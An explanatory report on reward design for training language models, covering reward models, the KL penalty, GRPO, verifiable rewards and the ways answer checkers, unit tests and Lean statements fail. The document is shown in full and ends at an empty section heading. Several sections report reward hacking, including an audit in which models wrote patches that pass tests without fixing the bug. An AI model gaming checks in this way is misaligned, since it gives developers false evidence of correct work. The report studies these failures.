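# Verifiable and learned rewards in training language models: when checks can replace human preferences, and how judge bias returns

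## How a reward trains a language model

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of existing text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question may not be a good answer, so developers train the model further. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable.

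The score for a response can come from a second model or from a program. The model is trained on people's comparisons between responses and predicts how well people would like a new one. The program checks the response, for instance by matching its final answer against the known solution. The same training algorithm can work with either because it receives only the score.

The prompt, x, is the text the model receives, and the response, y, is the text it produces. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. A language model is already a policy, written π(y | x), because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In each episode, the policy gets one prompt, writes one response and receives one reward, r(x, y).

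### From human comparisons to a reward model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) studied tasks that only human judgment defines, such as continuing a story in a positive tone or summarising a news article. They found early on that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. So they showed their labelers (people paid to judge texts) four responses to the same prompt and asked which was best.

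*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known version of this pipeline, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and OpenAI trained the language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt (K(K − 1)/2 for K responses). The training set for this step covered 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and response. The last step was reinforcement learning to increase that number, on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

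Turning comparisons into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that also serves to rate players from the results of their matches. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

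where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points 0.88. Training picks the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, with y_w the response that the labeler preferred and y_l the other. If the reward model puts the preferred response one point ahead, the pair adds 0.31 to this loss; if it puts that response one point behind, the pair adds 1.31.

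The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift, even if it differs from prompt to prompt, also leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward model's scores are therefore meaningful only for comparing responses to the same prompt, both in their order and in the gaps between them.

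The human preferences used to train a reward model are also noisy, so the model has to average over disagreements between labelers. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ziegler and colleagues labeled the texts themselves, they picked the same response out of four about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). They agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% of the sentiment items and 46% of the summaries of online posts. Some of this disagreement is due to carelessness, but much of it arises because two similar responses often have no right order.

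### The KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, one might simply train the policy to score as high as it can. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. They maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets its price. A response that training has made ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy pays a penalty of 2.3β.

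The reward model was trained only on responses from the early policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy starts to write differently. The KL penalty limits this drift, keeping the policy where the scores are still informative. It also keeps the responses varied, whereas maximising reward alone could lead the policy to produce a single high-scoring answer. In the storytelling task of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

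Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β magnifies differences in reward. Suppose two responses were equally probable at the start and one scores a single point higher. With β = 1, the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as probable. If the reward model gave that point by mistake, the policy will still choose that response over the other almost every time.

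The same paper uses this solution to train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method, known as DPO, still needs preference data.

### A program in place of the reward model

For some tasks, a program can check a response without human judgment, by comparing the final number in a solution with the answer key or running generated code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training on such checks. The recipe keeps the objective above, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. It used roughly 30,000 prompts, which included school and competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The reward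 itself needs no comparisons between responses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes RLVR as eliminating the training of a reward model, although Tulu 3 still trained one on preference data and applied RLVR to models that had already gone through preference training. In the final runs, the reward model gave no rewards, but its parameters were used to initialize an auxiliary model that estimates how much reward to expect.

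### GRPO: scoring a response against its group

Whatever the source of the reward, the algorithm compares it with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy normally scores on that prompt. The difference between the two is called the advantage. The comparison is necessary because a reward of 1 carries a lot of information if the policy almost never solves the problem and none if it always does.

InstructGPT and Tulu 3 used an algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains an additional value model to estimate the baseline. This takes a lot of memory and computation, since the value model is typically about as large as the policy. The value model is also hard to train because it has to make an estimate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) removed the value model and used the policy's other attempts at the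 same prompt to supply the baseline. This method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is among the most widely adopted algorithms for RLVR, according to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026). One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy writes G responses to one prompt.
2. The scorer gives each response a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
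4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).
5. It raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

GRPO limits the policy update with a clipping rule from PPO. Once the probability of a token in a good response has risen by a set fraction since the response was generated, raising it further does not improve the objective. The same applies to lowering the probability of tokens in bad responses. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss so that the penalty does not affect the group mean.

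Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a mathematics problem and a checker finds two of them correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two large positive numbers and the six small negative ones add up to zero. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.)

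The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the advantage depends on the company a response keeps:

| Correct responses | Group mean | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets a strong push upward, and a lone failure gets a strong push downward. In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards are equal, so every difference from the mean is zero and the reward does not push the policy in any direction, whether the responses were all right or all wrong. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in these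 checks, that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Adding a constant to every reward in a group doesn't affect training, because the mean rises by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect either, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold. Only the pattern of differences among responses to the same prompt matters, which is also all that a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained to estimate. Shao and colleagues make this connection, and their experiments show how little the algorithm depends on the type of scorer. They trained on mathematics with 64 responses per question, scored by a learned reward model that they had trained on the verdicts of a rule that checked answers.

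Some later recipes pair GRPO with a rule-based check and leave out the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to give the policy more room to explore, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. The penalty seems less necessary here because a rule that compares two numbers has no training data, so there is less risk of the policy moving outside the region where the scorer is accurate. Some risk remains unless the rule correctly scores every response the policy might write.

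### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The algorithm maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what the developers actually want. A reward model's score is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for quality. A final answer that matches the reference answer is a proxy for a sound solution.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment of this problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom,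 no such reversal is possible, even though the reward ignores the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but this is rare. They prove that, over the set of all policies that choose with some randomness, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. The proof shows that a reversal is possible, but doesn't establish whether a particular training run will find the bad policy.

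*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome instead. It occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. In the paper's traffic example, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the road flows freely while everyone else waits. A broader working definition counts any increase in the proxy reward that leaves what the proxy was meant to measure no better, or makes it worse. Detecting reward hacking requires a reference reward, which is a more trusted score that isn't used in training. Typically, the two rewards rise together for a while, then the reference falls while the proxy keeps rising.

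Early work on language models hinted that a policy can exploit flaws in its reward. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the summarisers of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the policy had learned to exploit that shortcut. Training on checks carries a similar risk. In *Tulu 3*, runs with a weaker KL penalty drifted further from the starting model, and their average score across a broad set of tests typically fell as they drifted. The checker had measured only whether answers to one kind of problem were correct. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong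 answers.

A check takes little compute and is consistent, but many tasks have none, so developers use a judge, a model that scores responses as a person might. When can a check replace human preference data? And when a judge replaces the check, which of the judge's errors pass through the group baseline and end up in the trained model?

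## What makes a task checkable, and how checks fail

A verifiable reward is a number that a fixed program computes from the prompt, the response and usually a reference that people prepared in advance, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi write it as r = V(x, y, y*), where x is the prompt, y is the response, y* is the reference and V is the verifier, which returns 1 if the response passes and 0 otherwise. People exercise judgment only beforehand, when they write the reference and decide what V should compare.

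Calling a task verifiable implies that it has a right answer, that a program can recognise that answer, and that the program tests for what the developers want. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The question of why a certain bridge collapsed has a right answer, but no simple program can tell the correct explanation from a plausible wrong one. A program can check without error whether a product description is under 100 words, but a short description isn't necessarily a good one.

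### What each kind of check compares

Five kinds of check are common:

| Check | What the program examines | What it compares this with | What it leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer | A reference answer | The working |
| Unit tests | The output of the submitted code on chosen inputs | The expected output | All other inputs |
| Proof checking | A proof in a formal language | A formal statement | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
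| End-state check | The computer's state after an agent stops | Conditions that describe the goal | How the agent got there |
| Constraint check | A property of the text, such as its length | A limit given in the prompt | Everything else about the text |

To match answers, a program usually extracts the final answer from the response, rewrites it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. The test can compare characters, compare numbers within a tolerance, or use algebra software. If the reference is 1/2 and the response gives 0.5, comparing characters rejects the answer, while comparing numbers accepts it.

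In larger coding tasks, the response is a patch, a set of edits to existing software. It passes if the tests that failed because of the bug now succeed. Proof checking requires a language such as Lean, in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a small trusted program, the kernel, to verify it. Constraint checks often need no separate reference because the prompt contains the condition. Similarly, the rules of sudoku are enough to check a completed grid.

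End-state checks are for agents, models that operate software over many steps. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent for desktop programs, defines a task as an instruction and an environment, which is a machine with an operating system, applications and files. The agent works from screenshots, clicking and typing until it stops or runs out of steps. A verifier then inspects the final state of the machine and returns 1 or 0. The record of the agent's actions would not be enough, because an agent can report that it saved a file when the file isn't there.

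### The asymmetry between solving and checking

Checks are attractive for training because many tasks take far less work to check than to solve. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as one example. Another is a large website, which takes engineers years to code but which any user can try out in minutes. Other tasks take as much work to check as to do, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

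People can make checking easier relative to solving by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases let a checker assess code without reading it. Developers who build a training set for RLVR prepare each reference once, and the checking program uses it for every response to that prompt, so any mistake in the reference recurs each time.

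Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

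One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests candidate solutions, has optimised solutions to problems of this type. Any proposed packing is easy to verify, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from these conditions: the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and AI systems have solved most of those benchmarks. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. With few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, we can't tell how much of the progress is due to checkability.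 Nobody has measured whether the relationship is proportional either, so the conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a law.

Most checks in RLVR fail the fifth condition because they return only 1 or 0. Wei suggests averaging over many examples. This gives a smooth measure of a model's quality, but it doesn't rank two correct answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison GRPO needs.

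### Hard cases

A proof in prose is usually right or wrong, and mathematicians can mostly agree on which, but no simple rule can check the argument. If the problem has a numerical result, developers can check only that result against an answer key. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning then earns the full reward, which Gupta and Joshi count as an error if the developers wanted valid reasoning. Developers can instead translate the mathematics into Lean, where a formal version of the proof may be checkable, but the check is then reliable only if the translation is accurate. One pipeline in their survey that translates answers and then tries to prove them reached a precision of 84.5%, meaning that about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong.

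For a database query, the program can run the query and compare its rows with those from a reference query. This resembles answer matching, but like a unit test, it can miss errors that the test data doesn't expose. Suppose the task is to list the customers who ordered something in 2025, and the model's query leaves out the year. If the test database holds only orders from 2025, the wrong query returns the right rows. The references can also be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of such tasks.

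A computer task with a known start and goal is checkable if developers can recreate the start exactly and write down the goal as conditions on files and settings. Writing those conditions is difficult because, as *UI-Mate* points out, users leave much unsaid, such as which template to use or how to name the file. Whoever writes the verifier has to choose one reading or allow for several. The verifier also misses damage elsewhere on the machine unless someone wrote a condition for it. An all-or-nothing reward is also coarse for long tasks, because it scores a nearly finished spreadsheet the same as one the agent never opened. On *UI-Mate*'s own benchmark of 100 office tasks, the agent fully completed 41.0% but averaged 76.9% on a measure of partial progress.

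A summary has no single right answer. A program can check that it is short and that every name in it appears in the original article, but a bad summary can pass both tests. Accuracy is closer to a matter of fact, but checking it can take longer than writing the summary. Beyond accuracy, what people want is partly a matter of taste, which is why the researchers and hired labelers in Ziegler and colleagues' work so often chose different summaries.

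A medical exam question about the standard treatment for a disease has a reference answer. Advice to a patient is harder to check because it depends on that person's history and wishes, and its effects may take years to appear. Some advice may well have been best, but no program can look up which during training. A developer who trains a model on exam questions is using textbook knowledge as a proxy for good advice.

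### How many questions a rule can check

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed real examination questions and found that 60.3% of mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, compared with 45.4% of questions from many subjects. Their training material came from 773,000 Chinese school mathematics problems and 638,000 college-level examination questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The reference answers to their mathematics test questions averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems. Results from GSM8K and MATH therefore come from unusually checkable questions.

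The remaining questions had right answers, which were supplied as references, but there was no rule that could recognise a correct answer in different wording. Su and colleagues instead used language models to compare responses with the references, and two different models agreed on nearly all verdicts. This agreement doesn't prove that the models were right, but it suggests that the references were definite enough to judge by.

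The form of the question matters as much as the subject. The college questions were multiple-choice until Su and colleagues removed the wrong options to get free-form answers. A program could have checked every original question by comparing letters, but it would also have rewarded guesses. Examination questions are also written to be marked, so the share of everyday requests that a rule can check is probably lower than either figure.

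### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that pass, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of right responses that fail. If a policy writes 80 wrong and 20 right answers and the verifier accepts 4 of the wrong ones and rejects 5 of the right ones, then ρ⁺ is 5% and ρ⁻ is 25%. In training, a false positive rewards a wrong response, while a false negative withholds reward from a right one. How much harm either error does depends largely on whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

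The kind of mistake a verifier tends to make depends on what it checks. A matching rule accepts only the forms of a right answer that its programmers allowed for, so it mostly errs by rejecting right answers. A test suite accepts a program unless some test exposes a fault, so a suite with few tests mostly errs by accepting faulty programs. After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what the checker tests and who built it, not on the family it belongs to. Verifiers that are language models tend to err by accepting, with exceptions.

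### Answer rules that reject right answers

The most detailed audit of answer rules is Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026). Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites has made a false negative, so no human needs to adjudicate. Other rewrites changed the meaning on purpose, to test for false positives. The audit used 43 transformations in all and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers are configurations of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. One expects LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other expects plain expressions.

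| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up and comparison, from the DeepSeekMath line of work | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade: compare text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

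Both versions of Math-Verify accepted one half in LaTeX notation and rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. They disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a reported accuracy can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely mention. The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite; its only failures were crashes and other cases in which it returned no verdict. If the training software gives no points after a crash, the crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection.

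These percentages don't estimate how often the checkers fail in training. Xin tested constructed rewrites instead of answers from a model, and about half of the rewrites used to test the LaTeX configuration were changes to spaces or punctuation, which inflates the share of failures from that source. The audit also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is claimed to handle, so the four figures come from somewhat different test sets. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin created to cover rare forms, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, which is still a large difference between checkers.

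Checkers also reject correct answers in real responses. Gupta and Joshi report a study of rule-based mathematics checkers in which at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, which led to the development of TinyV, a small model that re-examines rejections.

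Answer rules can also accept wrong answers. Xin's cascade allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which is sensible for a rounded decimal but wrong for a count. If the reference is 10,000, the cascade accepts 10,001. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was above it. The false-positive rate averaged over all sizes was 16.0%, even though the size of the reference predicts when the error occurs.

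### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, averaged 9.6 tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found that this was too few. In one task, the program had to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the list to a set, which does not preserve order. Python often returns small whole numbers from a set in ascending order, so the program passed all the original tests. A test with two lists containing 6, 8 and 1 exposed the fault.

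Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write difficult inputs, varied these automatically and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. This raised the average to 764.1 tests per task. Across 26 models, the largest drop in measured success rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had, and some models changed places in the ranking. A few of the benchmark's reference solutions were also wrong.

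The models and tasks in that study are now old, but the problem persists in larger ones. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and asked language models for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models had been shown part of the correct fix, and the newer model's rate was 32.0% without it. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix is not always wrong. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates with part of the fix shown were 8.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

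An attack shows which wrong answers the tests would accept, but an ordinary model may submit far fewer of them. To estimate how often wrong answers pass in practice, Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and had therefore entered the training data of an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% differed from the reference on a case in the bug report, and a model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. No person checked those verdicts. In a second collection of 384 patches, the model judged 2.3% to be wrong fixes.

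Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult tasks from the same benchmark, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions. Adding tests is not a safe remedy by itself. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix because of faults such as a wrong file path or an inverted condition, so training with them would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

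### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel is about as trustworthy as a check can be, but it certifies only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows how often this is done incorrectly. Some translations leave out part of the problem, such as a request to say when two sides of an inequality are equal. Others contain formulas that look right but mean something else in Lean, where subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. If the assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is trivially provable, since anything follows from a contradiction.

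Their automatic tools produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of five benchmarks. Many warnings concern harmless code and the versions overlap, so the total is not a count of errors. For 398 warnings, the tools supplied a formal certificate that the statement was defective, and 208 of those came from one benchmark, ProverBench.

The defects lower some scores and raise others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written and corrected them by hand. Two theorem-proving models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. A translation that is weaker than the original problem raises scores, and repairing such statements in the benchmark ProofNet lowered the models' success rates. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of an open problem posed by the mathematician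 Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was easier than the question Erdős had meant to ask.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had verified, and at least three proofs claimed as DeepSeek-Prover-V2's depended on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but no such fix could have caught the Erdős error, because that proof was valid and the mistake was in the statement it proved.

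## When checked success can replace human preference data

Developers train reward models because they cannot write a program that recognises a good summary or a considerate reply. Where they can write one, collecting human comparisons looks like a detour. The argument for leaving preferences out of training on such a task rests on four claims:

1. Passing the check is what the developers want.
2. The check stays accurate on the responses that the policy writes during training.
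3. The policy sometimes passes, so there is a success to reinforce.
4. Whatever the check ignores comes to no harm, or other training supplies it.

If all four conditions hold, human comparisons add little except noise. A person comparing two long solutions to a hard problem may well prefer the clearer one, even when its final answer is wrong.

Passing the check is nearly what the developers want for an examination problem, but clearly not for a product description that only has to stay under 100 words. It is harder to say whether the check stays accurate during training, because almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of responses, as Gupta and Joshi note, while a policy in training keeps changing what it writes. Most of the experiments concern the remaining claims, that the policy is able to succeed and that what the check misses does no harm.

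### Training on checks alone

The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It prompted the model only to write a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own pair of tags.

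The reward was the sum of two rule-based parts with equal weight. The accuracy part matched answers for mathematics and ran test cases for programs. The format part checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, so the rules scored about 5.3 million responses, more than human labelers could practically have compared.

DeepSeek says it kept reward models out of this training because it had seen policies learn to hack them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them along the way takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. It trusted the rules enough to constrain the policy only lightly. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point.

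On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human competitor's. The responses also grew longer during training without any reward for length, and the policy increasingly reviewed its own steps and tried alternative approaches.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, tested something more modest, since they ran RLVR after preference training and not in place of it. Their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, shows what each kind of training contributed:

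| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's response to an everyday request over one from GPT-4 Turbo. Preference training raised that score by 19.4 points but lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 3.5. RLVR, which rewards answers that pass a check, then raised the MATH score by 7.4 points and barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 score.

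The gain on MATH was much smaller in the other two models. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points on MATH, 3.3 on GSM8K and 1.3 on IFEval. The 70-billion-parameter model did not gain a full point on any of them. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8-billion-parameter model from several saved versions by their scores on MATH and IFEval, which makes its gains on those two benchmarks look somewhat larger than they are.

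One of their side experiments tests the replacement argument more directly. Training on GSM8K with the check alone gave better GSM8K results than training with the check plus a reward model's score. Adding the score seemed mainly to make the average over other benchmarks more erratic. If labelers' preferences carried useful information about school mathematics beyond whether the answer is right, this reward model's score did not provide it.

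### Which rewards serve which tasks

R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. It passed only 46.6% of the IFEval prompts, even though a program can check whether a response follows those instructions. They weren't among its training tasks, and learning to solve mathematics problems had not taught it to follow formatting requests.

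DeepSeek then built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language. This addition slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read.
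3. It fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning responses that had passed a correctness test, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps, with rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones.

Preference-based rewards entered only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because DeepSeek found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The scores after each stage were as follows:

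| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2 are preference benchmarks that use an LLM judge to compare responses to open-ended requests. Rule-based training in the second stage recovered most of the mathematics performance lost in the first fine-tuning but had little effect on either benchmark. The big improvements on these benchmarks came from examples at the start and from the last stage, which included the reward models.

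Part of the last jump on ArenaHard may come from using a similar judge in training and testing, because DeepSeek made the training pairs for its helpfulness model with the ArenaHard prompt format. The last stage also added new general prompts and more rule-based training, so the table doesn't show how much the preference rewards contributed on their own. Making the model more readable lowered some scores: R1-Zero outscored the finished R1 on graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%).

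The division of labour in the final stage shows how much the checks had replaced:

| What the reward covers | Source of the reward | What DeepSeek built it from |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming, logic | Rules | Reference answers and test cases |
| Helpfulness | Reward model that reads only the final summary | 66,000 pairs of responses |
| Harmlessness | Reward model that reads the reasoning too | 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe |
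| Language of the reasoning | Word count | The share of words in the target language |

An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, produced all 66,000 comparisons. It judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept the pairs with a clear winner. A model's judgment, rather than a check, had therefore replaced human preference data in the helpfulness reward. People still verified and wrote examples for fine-tuning, and DeepSeek also relied on such examples for tasks for which it had no reliable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as such a task and calls extending pure reinforcement learning to it an open challenge.

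Research systems from 2026 divide tasks in a similar way. The desktop agent UI-Mate learns from programs that inspect the final state of the machine. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses unit tests to reward bug fixes, but for short stories it uses an LLM judge that compares each story with a human-written one. The paper calls both rewards verifiable, although for this report's purposes the judge's verdict is a learned reward.

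### When the policy rarely succeeds

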